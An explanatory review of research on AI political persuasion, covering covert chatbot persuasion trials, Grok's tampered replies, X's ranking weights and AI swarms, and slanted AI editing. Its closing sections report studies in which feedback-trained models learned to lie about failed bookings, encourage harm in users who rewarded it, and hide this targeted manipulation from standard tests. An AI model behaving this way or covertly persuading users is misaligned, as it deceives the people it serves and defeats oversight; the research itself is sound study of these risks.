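A chatbot cannot change the mind of a voter who never talks to it, however well it argues. The experiments that paid people to talk to a chatbot avoided this problem. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for it by splitting persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A person must first receive a message, meaning they are exposed to it, and then accept it, meaning they change a belief or decision because of it. The average effect on a population is roughly the share of people who receive the message multiplied by its effect on those people.

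In experiments with more than 10,000 Americans, chatbots and campaign videos were about equally persuasive once people had received them. A chat and a three-minute video each raised support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of the increase remained five weeks later. Newer models have since been more persuasive than such videos.

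The researchers then looked for people who would talk to a political chatbot outside a survey. They spent about $200 on advertisements on Meta's platforms and got 55 conversations. When they offered people a dollar to take part, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73, fewer than 1%, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The cheapest method was to hire people from Prolific, a website for survey takers, at $2.39 a conversation. If each conversation has a lasting effect of 5 points, twenty conversations gain one supporter, which is how the researchers estimated a cost of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter. They put the cost for ordinary video advertising at $100 per persuaded voter.

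This comparison, which Simon and others have cited, depends heavily on the assumption that the videos would keep only 1% of their effect outside a survey while the chatbot would keep all of it. The 1% was the lowest guess from 12 experts whom the researchers had asked how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive on YouTube, where people pay less attention. With the median guess, 14%, the videos would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter. The 2025 result is therefore poor evidence that chatbots are the cheaper way to persuade.

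Their point about scale is better supported. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so hiring all of them would win about 5,500 votes. Showing the paid advertisement to 130 million adults would win perhaps 57,000 votes.

### A chatbot that argued quietly for eight weeks

The owner of a popular chatbot could, without recruiting anyone, have it slip political arguments into conversations about other things. This is covert persuasion, whereas overt persuasion argues openly for a view. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* describes the best test of covert persuasion so far.

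In the summer of 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot service much like the commercial ones and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it through tasks such as planning trips. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The other two groups used the ordinary version. At the end, one of these two groups, with 632 people, also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

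The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. They had picked the subject because it touches on jobs, taxes and money, and they expected nearly everyone to come across it. After five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which brought the figure to 60% by the end. That figure counts any mention of basic income. Only 44% of the group ever had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side, and the average was 1.2 such conversations per person in eight weeks.

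| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no question (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Median length of the sentences about basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

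The 95% interval for the one-point shift runs from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 3.7, so the covert effect on the yes-or-no question could easily be zero.

Low exposure only partly explains why covert arguments had less effect than overt ones. Among people who had actually received a covert argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the overt effect. People whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to argue changed their views no more than the others did. The most likely reason is that a passing remark about basic income, in a conversation about something else, gives people little to think about.

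An earlier pilot on the same service supports this explanation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about half as much as the overt conversation about basic income. Some of the shift remained after three weeks, but almost none after nine. An AI can evidently persuade people without telling them it is trying to, provided they spend the conversation on the subject.

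The tenfold gap between covert and overt persuasion is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation, but might have measured the covert effect weeks after a participant last saw a covert argument. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to persuade them covertly within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was about 0.10 standard deviations. This is consistent with an effect that fades quickly, though those people may have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers had planned another survey a month later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift lasted.

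They also argue that covert persuasion could drive away a company's users. The group that received it found the service slightly more biased and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But this group trusted the service as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. The researchers paid everyone to use the service, so these results are weak evidence about whether real customers would leave.

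The trial is strong evidence against the fear that a company could swing an election by secretly adding a few lines to its chatbot's instructions, but weaker evidence about other methods. It covered one subject, on which few Americans have firm views, so covert arguments would probably do even less on abortion, where views are firmer. But a company could slant its answers on many subjects at once, train the model to be more persuasive or steer it toward biased sources. The chatbot also had to wait for a natural opening, whereas a social media feed can show people posts on subjects they have shown no interest in. Participants also heard from only one assistant, so the trial didn't test the synthetic consensus that a swarm of accounts might create by seeming to agree.

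### Grok in May 2025

An AI that raises a subject without waiting for a natural opening can reach people much faster, but they are also more likely to notice. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on Musk's platform X when a user tags it. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics. Grok gave them, then added a monologue about attacks on white farmers. Newsday (2025) reports that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply on the same subject.

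Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa, whose government strongly denies them. *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports that Grok attributed the replies to an instruction from the company. That is weak evidence, because chatbots can invent explanations for their behaviour. But late the next day xAI confirmed that someone had changed Grok's instructions to require a specific response on a political topic. The company called the change unauthorised and promised to publish the instructions and stop employees from altering them without review.

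Within hours, one edit had changed what Grok told people across X, most of whom had asked about something unrelated to South Africa. An operator with thousands of fake accounts would struggle to match that. But most of Grok's replies reach few people. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025, a period that includes the episode. The median reply had 44 views and no likes or reposts, and 77% of users in the sample asked Grok only one question. The median doesn't show whether some replies spread widely. The sample also left out exchanges with deleted posts, so it may have missed many of Grok's replies about South Africa, which soon disappeared from X.

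The same sample shows that people talk about politics far more with an assistant built into a social platform than with a private one. About 38% of the exchanges with Grok touched on politics, while less than 1% of conversations in the eight-week trial concerned the coming midterm elections. The two studies classified conversations differently, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. An assistant inside X would therefore have many more natural openings for political persuasion than the chatbot in the trial had.

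The episode ended quickly because the replies were absurd. If someone had told Grok to slant its answers only when people asked about South Africa, users would have found it much harder to notice, and journalists might never have written about it. So the known cases are a poor guide to how often owners tamper with their chatbots. Publishing a chatbot's instructions doesn't prevent offensive replies. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that in July 2025 xAI updated its public instructions to tell Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and that Grok afterwards posted antisemitic comments.

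None of this coverage shows whether Grok changed anyone's mind about South Africa. People who asked about baseball and got replies about South Africa had good reason to think something was wrong with the chatbot, which probably made it less persuasive.

### What people think of AI campaigners

Campaigns that use AI openly may lose goodwill before a conversation begins. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue they cared about. Each person then read about an opposing campaign that wanted to talk to them. The campaign would use either a human or a chatbot, and its stated aim was either to inform or to persuade.

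On a seven-point scale, people rated outreach by chatbot less acceptable than outreach by a human, by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in Britain. When a chatbot was used, they also thought worse of the organisation behind it, saw more of a threat to their freedom to decide, expected less good to come of it and were keener to avoid the campaign in future. A stated aim to persuade had similar effects, whether the outreach came from a chatbot or a human. The combined effect of using a chatbot and stating an aim to persuade was the sum of the two effects in the United States and less than the sum in Britain, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected the combination to provoke an especially bad reaction.

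But people were no less willing to talk to the chatbot than to the human, perhaps because few wanted to talk to an opposing campaign. Average willingness was below the scale's midpoint in both countries. A campaign that only counted conversations might therefore never notice that its chatbot was damaging its reputation.

These were reactions to a written description, and people may feel differently about a real chatbot that is polite and well informed. Disapproval also doesn't necessarily protect people from persuasion, since labeling AI-written messages didn't change how persuasive they were in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. The penalty falls mostly on campaigns that admit to using AI. An operator that passes its accounts off as people avoids the penalty until someone exposes them, and a foreign operator may have no reputation to lose.

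### Multiplying reach by effect

Suppose 1% of a population has one overt conversation with an AI, and each conversation produces a shift of 21 percentage points. The average shift across the population is 0.21 points (0.01 × 21). If only 14% of the effect remains outside the experiment, the shift is about 0.03 points, or roughly 1,500 votes in a state where five million people vote.

This calculation mixes two studies and only illustrates scale. The 21 points come from the trial on basic income, while the 14% is the experts' median guess about video advertisements. The 1% is invented, though it is close to the response that Chen and colleagues got when they offered people a dollar. Even 0.21 points would overstate the effect of a campaign that wants everyone to move the same way. In the trial, the chatbot argued against each person's own view, pushing supporters of basic income one way and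 opponents the other. A real campaign would spend many of its conversations on people who already agreed with it.

The result is much larger if people talk with such systems every day. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots. Suppose they all had one conversation a day. In the last week of September 2026, with the midterm elections approaching, 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting. At that rate, about a quarter of these users, or an eighth of all adults, would raise the subject at least once in eight weeks (1 − 0.9949^56 is about 0.25). If the chatbot argued openly with each of them and shifted their views by 21 points, the average shift across all adults would be 2.6 points, or 0.37 points if 14% of the effect lasted. That is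 about twelve times as large as before, entirely because the chatbot reaches more people.

This version is also too generous. Many people who use chatbots don't use them every day, and those who discuss elections with them probably do so repeatedly, so fewer different people have these discussions. These people also tend to follow politics closely, and their minds are hard to change. Claude's users may not be typical either; Epoch AI estimates that only about 4% of American adults used it in a given week in spring 2026. And if a chatbot argued with an eighth of the country, newspapers would soon report it.

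Covert persuasion is harder to notice and doesn't require the user's cooperation. The trial's one-point effect was an average over the whole group, including people the arguments never reached. If half of all adults used a chatbot with the same secret instruction, the population would shift by about half a point. That is more than the 0.37 points from open argument, although the true shift could be zero.

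Multiplying reach by effect also leaves out any influence that builds up over repeated conversations. Daily contact might renew an effect before it faded, or make people trust the chatbot more. In the trial, average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks. The weekly surveys afterwards showed no sign that the effects of the covert arguments were building up, but people received little more than one argument each on average, so the trial could hardly test this.

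People may also start to ask chatbots for political advice. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that some voters did so before the midterms. Requests for a voting recommendation are still rare, at about 0.01% of Claude conversations in that September week. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. It also found that the share of conversations about politics rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May, so political use grows when votes are at stake. A person who asks a chatbot whom to vote for has chosen to receive its answer, and may be undecided enough to accept it.

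## Whether engagement-ranked feeds carry AI-made posts further

A chatbot's answer usually reaches only the person who asked, but a post can reach people who never looked for it. The platform's ranking system largely determines how many people see it. If that system favours the kinds of post that AI makes well, an AI or its operator could reach a large audience at almost no cost. Otherwise, hardly anyone will see most of what it posts.

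### How X scores a post

X is the best-documented example because it has published much of its ranking code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of that code, explains what happens when someone opens the For You feed, which mixes posts from accounts they follow with posts from strangers.

1. The software gathers a few thousand candidate posts.
2. For each post, a model predicts how likely this user is to react in each of about sixty ways, such as liking it, replying or blocking its author.
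3. The software multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results.
4. It adjusts the totals, for instance to stop one author from filling the feed, and selects 50 posts.
5. It runs a last set of checks, drops any posts that fail them, and shows the user 35.

X has changed the weights several times. In March 2023 Twitter, as X was then called, became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. NYU's CSMaP noted in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* that a reply counted 27 times as much as a retweet, and a like half as much as a retweet. Twitter soon revised the published weights, and *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives a reply half its earlier weight.

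X has since replaced the whole system. It released the new one on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The new system predicts reactions with a model adapted from Grok, and its documentation, xAI's *X algorithm*, says that the company removed every hand-made feature. But people still choose how much weight each predicted reaction gets. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) reports that X published the working values on August 13. Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026) lists 20 points for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, a quotation or a private share, 4 for following the author, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

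Some reactions count against a post. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each release of the code with Claude's help, puts the August weight for pressing "not interested" at −43.2. The table uses the August weights and invented probabilities to compare two posts, a recipe and an insult aimed at a politician.

| Predicted reaction | Weight | Recipe | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
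| Like | 0.5 | 10% chance, 0.050 points | 4% chance, 0.020 points |
| Reply | 5 | 1% chance, 0.050 points | 5% chance, 0.250 points |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% chance, −0.043 points | 0.5% chance, −0.216 points |
| Total | | 0.057 points | 0.054 points |

The insult would score nearly three times as much as the recipe on likes and replies alone, but a half-percent chance that the user will press "not interested" would put the insult slightly behind. Whether a hostile post gets ahead therefore depends heavily on how well the model predicts who would rather not see it. Many annoyed people scroll on without pressing the button, or write an angry reply, which raises the score of similar posts in future.

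X seems to have been increasing the penalty. According to Mick, it had reached −55.72 by December, while a like had risen to 0.708.

### What the scoring means for AI accounts

The weights apply to predictions of how one reader will react, not to reactions a post has already received, so getting a thousand fake accounts to like a post doesn't add 500 points to its score. Fake likes may still help indirectly. Mick reports that early likes affect which new posts the system tries out on strangers, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* leaves open whether coordinated reactions affect the model's training.

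Several adjustments after the sum would affect a swarm differently from a person. When one author has several posts among the candidates, the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later ones keep less, down to a minimum of 25%. This holds back an account that posts all day, but not a hundred accounts that each post once. To give unknown authors a chance, the software in August could also lift one post by someone with fewer than 1,000 followers to about fifteenth place in a user's feed. By December the limit had risen to 50,000 followers. A new AI account could benefit from this as much as a new human one.

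Other rules work against such accounts. A post from an account the user doesn't follow loses a quarter of its score and has to pass 26 checks that don't apply to posts from followed accounts. X labels some AI-written replies "llm slop" for 30 days. It has also started to label posts that fish for replies, so that predicted replies no longer count towards their scores. Mick could not confirm that this last change was active, because one of the switches is missing from the public code. X also has a filter that would show only one copy of an image posted by many accounts, but it is switched off.

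A higher score also doesn't bring a proportionate gain in readers. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan pointed out that the posts' reach might have grown less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the post, because readers' reactions to a post affect who sees it next.

### How a small advantage can grow

Suppose that 10,000 people see a post at first, and that each view leads on average to R further views, because readers share the post or react in ways that get it shown to others. The first 10,000 views then lead to 10,000 × R more, those lead to 10,000 × R², and so on. As long as R is below 1, the total comes to

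total views = first views ÷ (1 − R).

At R = 0.5 the post gets 20,000 views in all, and at R = 0.9 it gets 100,000.

A ranking advantage that raises R by 10% therefore adds far more views when R is already close to 1. If R goes from 0.5 to 0.55, the total rises from 20,000 views to about 22,000. If R goes from 0.9 to 0.99, it rises from 100,000 to a million. Once R reaches 1, the formula no longer applies, and the post keeps spreading until it runs out of interested people who haven't seen it.

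An operator can use AI to increase either the number of first views or R. Twice as many accounts might provide twice as many first views, and so twice the total. Better posts would raise R, which could increase the total far more. Schroeder and colleagues predict that swarms will test huge numbers of small variations, and for this reason that testing matters more than the swarms' ability to run many accounts.

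But R changes as a post spreads. The ranking system shows the post first to the people most likely to react, so later readers are usually less interested. R also depends on what else is in the feed, so an operator's gain shrinks once rivals use AI too.

### What the ranking favours

Researchers have to look at real feeds to find out which kinds of post rank highest, because that depends on how people behave as well as on the published weights.

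Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's ranking system in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, using data from February 2023. The researchers asked about 800 users about posts the system had chosen for them and posts they would have seen in a chronological feed. Of the political posts the system chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. The users said the chosen posts made them feel worse about their opponents. They slightly preferred the system's choices overall, but not its choices of political posts.

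The researchers also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger and hostility but showed users more posts from their own side, partly because people often want to see their own side's hostile posts.

A newer study suggests the problem goes beyond politics. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes how Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and scored the posts in their feeds on the same values. X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts into the For You feed if they conflicted with a user's values than if they matched them. Bonk (2026), in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, reports that the effect was greater for Democrats. Part of the mismatch may arise simply because people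 choose whom to follow, so a feed that added strangers at random would probably also fit their values less well.

Human volunteers also differ in ways researchers can't control, so Morosini, Cen and colleagues used AI agents as test readers in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026). They ran 1,120 accounts on X from November 5 to 28, 2024, just after the American presidential election. Each account had one of 14 personas, built from census data and a survey of political types. In every session the agent looked at posts in both feeds and decided whether to like them, follow the author, read the replies or move on. Together the agents saw posts more than 200,000 times.

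The For You feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning material than the feed of followed accounts, but not significantly more left-leaning material. Agents with right-leaning personas saw less left-leaning material in For You than in the other feed. The researchers also changed the age, gender or location on some accounts without changing the agent's behaviour. These changes increased a given kind of material for some personas and reduced it for others, so they made little difference on average.

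The agents never replied to posts or shared them, although replies and shares have some of the largest weights in the ranking. Their likes also came from a language model's prediction of how, say, a conservative retiree behaves. X has since replaced the ranking system used in the test. But the results match those from real users in 2023, in which posts that provoked people also tended to get extra reach.

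Engagement-ranked feeds help provocative posts equally, whether an AI or a person writes them. An AI would gain an advantage over human agitators only if it were better at provoking reactions, which a model trained on engagement might be.

### Whether changing the feed changes people

Extra reach matters for influence only if seeing the posts affects people. The largest experiments on this took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election, with Meta's cooperation. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of users to a chronological feed for three months. More than 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil material, but more about politics and more from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes, political knowledge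 and feelings about the other party did not change measurably.

In another of these experiments, which involved 23,000 Facebook users, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut the material some users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. They found no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes.

Two later experiments on X did find effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, ran one of them without the platform's permission by having 1,256 people install a browser extension. The extension used a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, it moved these posts down the feed for some people and up for others. People who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer towards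 the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compared the shift to roughly three years of change in the country as a whole.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the other experiment in 2023 and published it in Nature as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several current issues. For example, they were about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. Users who switched in the other direction did not change in the same way. Neither switch affected how users felt about the two parties or which one they identified with.

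The last experiment explains much of the disagreement with the Meta studies. Those studies only switched the algorithm off, which had no clear effect on X either. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following those activists after returning to the chronological feed. If Facebook's ranking had shaped its users' habits over years, three months without it might not have undone that. The Meta studies therefore show that removing the ranking for a few months did little, but they don't rule out that it had already influenced users.

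A chronological feed also changes many things at once. On Facebook, it reduced incivility, which might have cancelled out the effect of showing more untrustworthy material. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position of one kind of post and measured the feelings most likely to respond to it. Meta had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the comparison feed was not its normal one.

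Two points of warmth is a small effect, and nobody knows how long it would last after the feed returned to normal. Piccardi and colleagues produced it by rearranging posts that other people had already written. Whoever controls the ranking can influence people slightly in this way, but an AI that only has accounts cannot.

In *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, Nasim Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues (2026) simulated a network with AI agents in place of human users. When the software recommended posts or new connections, the agents' opinions became more spread out and more extreme than without recommendations, by up to 0.12 on measures that run from 0 to 1. The agents remembered only their current opinion and could not pass posts on. The result describes how a language model answers when asked to play a stubborn or persuadable user.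 Real users might react quite differently, so the study adds little to the experiments with people.

### How much of the feed AI writes, and how well it does

The estimated share of posts written by AI varies widely by platform. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a detector over posts from January 2022 to October 2024. The share it classed as AI-written rose from about 2% to 37% on Medium, a site for essays, and from about 2% to 39% on Quora, a question-and-answer site. On Reddit it rose only from 1.3% to 2.5%. Perhaps people use AI more when they write long pieces to build an audience and less when they are chatting, though Reddit's volunteer moderators may also remove many AI-written posts. Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text, and these figures are now two years old.

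AI-written text doesn't seem to do especially well. Originality.ai, which sells an AI detector and so has a commercial interest in the subject, estimated that AI had written 54% of the longer posts on LinkedIn by October 2024, and that these posts got 45% less engagement than the others. Some of that gap may exist because people who let AI write their posts have fewer followers or less interesting things to say. Still, the result fits the common complaint that such posts all sound alike.

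AI-made pictures and videos can spread much further. DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied 120 Facebook pages that regularly posted AI-generated images, often to attract followers for spam or scams. One such image got 40 million views and was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023. Many people who saw such images did not follow the pages, so much of the audience must have come from Facebook's recommendations.

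*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) examined 91,452 misleading posts on X to which users had attached corrections. The AI-generated posts tended to come from smaller accounts than the other misleading posts, but were significantly more likely to go viral. They were also more often entertaining, and slightly less believable and less harmful. This is the most direct evidence that AI-made material can travel further than its author's following would suggest. But users mostly write corrections for posts that many people have already seen, so the sample leaves out AI fakes that nobody noticed and can't show how an average AI-made post performs.

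The average also matters less to an operator than to an ordinary user. Someone who posts ten thousand AI-made images needs only one of them to have an R close to 1, and the ranking system will promote that one without further effort from the operator. The operator has much less control over which image succeeds. A picture of a kitten in a flood may get millions of views without changing anyone's opinions.

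Feeds of only AI video have attracted people more easily than they have kept them. OpenAI launched one in its Sora app at the end of September 2025, a few days after Meta launched a similar feed called Vibes. Sora reached a million downloads in less than five days, but downloads fell sharply over the winter, and in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app. Video generation is expensive, so weak demand may not have been the only reason. Sora's decline also doesn't show that people avoid AI video elsewhere, since they can watch the same clips alongside other posts on TikTok or Instagram.

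### Small slants in AI-edited posts

AI can also affect a feed by editing posts that people write themselves. If a platform's button for improving drafts makes a post slightly more favourable to gun control, the author may not notice or care, but the same model might edit millions of posts.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, first tested whether language models slant people's posts when editing them. They told nine models to edit posts and arguments that people had written on 13 contested topics, keeping the original voice and meaning. Software then placed each text on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The edits shifted the stance of the texts. One of Google's Gemma models, for instance, made posts more favourable on every topic except atheism, where it made them less favourable. Models from different companies mostly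 slanted posts in similar directions.

The researchers then worked out what would happen if people read these posts, adjusted their opinions and wrote new posts for the AI to edit. In their model, everyone updates repeatedly:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts the person reads.

The number λ is a person's stubbornness. Someone with λ = 0.9 hardly moves, while someone with λ = 0.1 mostly follows others. The AI moves each post part of the way towards a position of its own, ν. If the author's opinion is x, readers see

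m × x + (1 − m) × ν.

With m = 0.9, for example, each edit moves a post a tenth of the way towards ν.

Suppose the average opinion is 0.5, the AI's position is 0.8 and m is 0.9. Editing everyone's posts once shifts the average by 0.03. But readers move a little towards the edited posts, then write slightly more favourable posts themselves, which the AI edits again. When everyone is equally stubborn and influence between people balances out, the final shift is the one-off shift multiplied by

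(1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)].

If λ is 0.3, the final shift is 0.057, nearly twice the one-off shift. If λ is 0.1, it is 0.14, almost five times the one-off shift. Even if nobody were stubborn, the feedback would stop moving the average at 0.8, because in this version of the model the AI never pulls anyone beyond its own position.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on part of the real Twitter network, with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million connections. They used the slants they had measured in Gemma and had the AI edit every post by 60% of users. The final shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the one-off shift, and it was greatest where opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. A large multiple of a tiny slant can still be a small change, so the 8.9 alone is weak evidence of how many people would end up with a different view.

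The slants were measured in real models, but the growth comes from the simulation's equations, and nobody has yet shown it in people. The simulated users accept every edit, get no news from outside the network, and always move towards what they read, whereas real people sometimes reject an argument and move away from it.

The result depends most on how stubborn people are, which λ measures. With m = 0.9, feedback makes the slant larger only if λ is below about 0.47. At λ = 0.6, the final shift would be 0.019, which is less than the one-off shift of 0.03. Experiments in which ordinary comments from peers barely changed people's views suggest that λ may be above 0.47 for many people, at least over short periods.

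LinkedIn offered such a button for more than two years but withdrew it in 2026. X's "Explain this post" feature has Grok add background to a post instead of rewriting it. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested Grok with X's published instructions on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing abortion, and collected 1,170 statements. Grok's statements supported the post's view 24 percentage points more often when the post opposed abortion. The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Without the guideline to challenge mainstream narratives, the gap shrank by 20 points and was no longer statistically significant.

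That guideline doesn't mention abortion, and there is no sign that X meant it to affect what Grok wrote about the subject. The slant is therefore a good example of unplanned influence, although X could produce the same kind on purpose just as easily. The posts dated from 2016, and another AI judged which side each statement supported, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The test also didn't measure whether Grok's writing changed any reader's mind.

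### Who gains from a flood of posts

Engagement-ranked feeds promote posts that provoke people and demote posts that bore them, and most AI-made posts will probably be dull. Publishing a million dull posts doesn't raise the predicted reactions to any of them. If users start to press "not interested" more often on posts that look machine-made, the ranking model will learn to predict that too, and human authors who write in the same style will also lose readers.

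Many good AI-made posts would hurt newcomers in a different way, by increasing competition for the 35 places in each user's feed. Original posts from accounts the user already follows would be less affected, since X doesn't cut their scores by a quarter or put them through the extra checks.

Users who can't tell which strangers are real may also turn to well-known accounts, as Schroeder and colleagues expect. X's trial slots for smaller accounts counter this only slightly, since they show each user about one such post at a time. A shift to well-known accounts could make it harder than it is today for an AI to reach people through ten thousand new accounts, but an AI that writes or edits posts for someone with ten million followers would already have an audience.

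## Whether training for engagement teaches AI to manipulate

An AI that writes posts for a popular account can also learn from how the account's followers react. If its owner rewards it for clicks, likes or return visits, training makes it write more of whatever got them, whether or not it was true.

Suppose a chatbot gives honest answers 90% of the time and flattering ones 10% of the time. Users press thumbs-up on 50% of the honest answers and 60% of the flattering ones, and the owner trains each new version to imitate the answers users approved. Each round multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.2 (0.6 ÷ 0.5). After twelve rounds, about half the answers are flattering, although users only slightly preferred them. This can happen even if the chatbot has no goals, including the goal of gaining power.

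Rewarding engagement can make a chatbot more deceptive in the same way if lies please people more than the truth and they don't find out. If honest answers please them more, the same training makes the chatbot more honest.

### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small, freely downloadable models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for simulated audiences. In the social media task, a model read a news article and wrote posts about it. GPT-4o mini played 20 users with different biographies, who compared two posts at a time, commented on them and chose one. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the winning posts. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the users' comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

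The table gives results for the second version, on 1,024 new articles. GPT-4o judged which posts were harmful.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| How often the trained model beat its earlier self | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Posts with disinformation, before and after | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour, before and after | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% |

El and Zou report that Qwen's engagement rose 7.5% while its disinformation rose 188.6%, from about 17 posts to about 49. One of these posts changed a bombing's death toll from "at least 78" to 80. Llama's posts also won more often after training but contained less disinformation than before, so a model can become more popular without becoming less truthful.

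The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with users described only by demographic details, such as age and income. Averaged over both models and both kinds of training, disinformation on social media rose by 9% with these users, compared with 71% for the first audience. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The most reliable result comes from a separate election task, in which campaign statements became more populist with both audiences.

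A simulated audience is a poor stand-in for people on social media. GPT-4o mini read both posts and had to choose one, whereas people can scroll past, and some will already know the death toll. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented facts, and that a model might win partly because its style suits the simulated audience. They did test one trained model on people, who preferred its sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. This suggests that skills learned from a simulated audience can work on people, but it doesn't show that deception caused the preference, or that people would respond to the social media posts as the simulated audience did.

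### Learning whom to deceive

A model can also learn to deceive only the people who reward it for doing so. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the tool the model used to book a ticket failed. Users gave worse ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted that encouragement.

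The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. This earned it the best ratings from both groups. It also hid the problem, because the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't change.

Adding safety training did little to prevent the behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Having another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble, and AI played all the users. Their experiment therefore shows that training on ratings can produce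 targeted manipulation, but not how often it would do so with real users.

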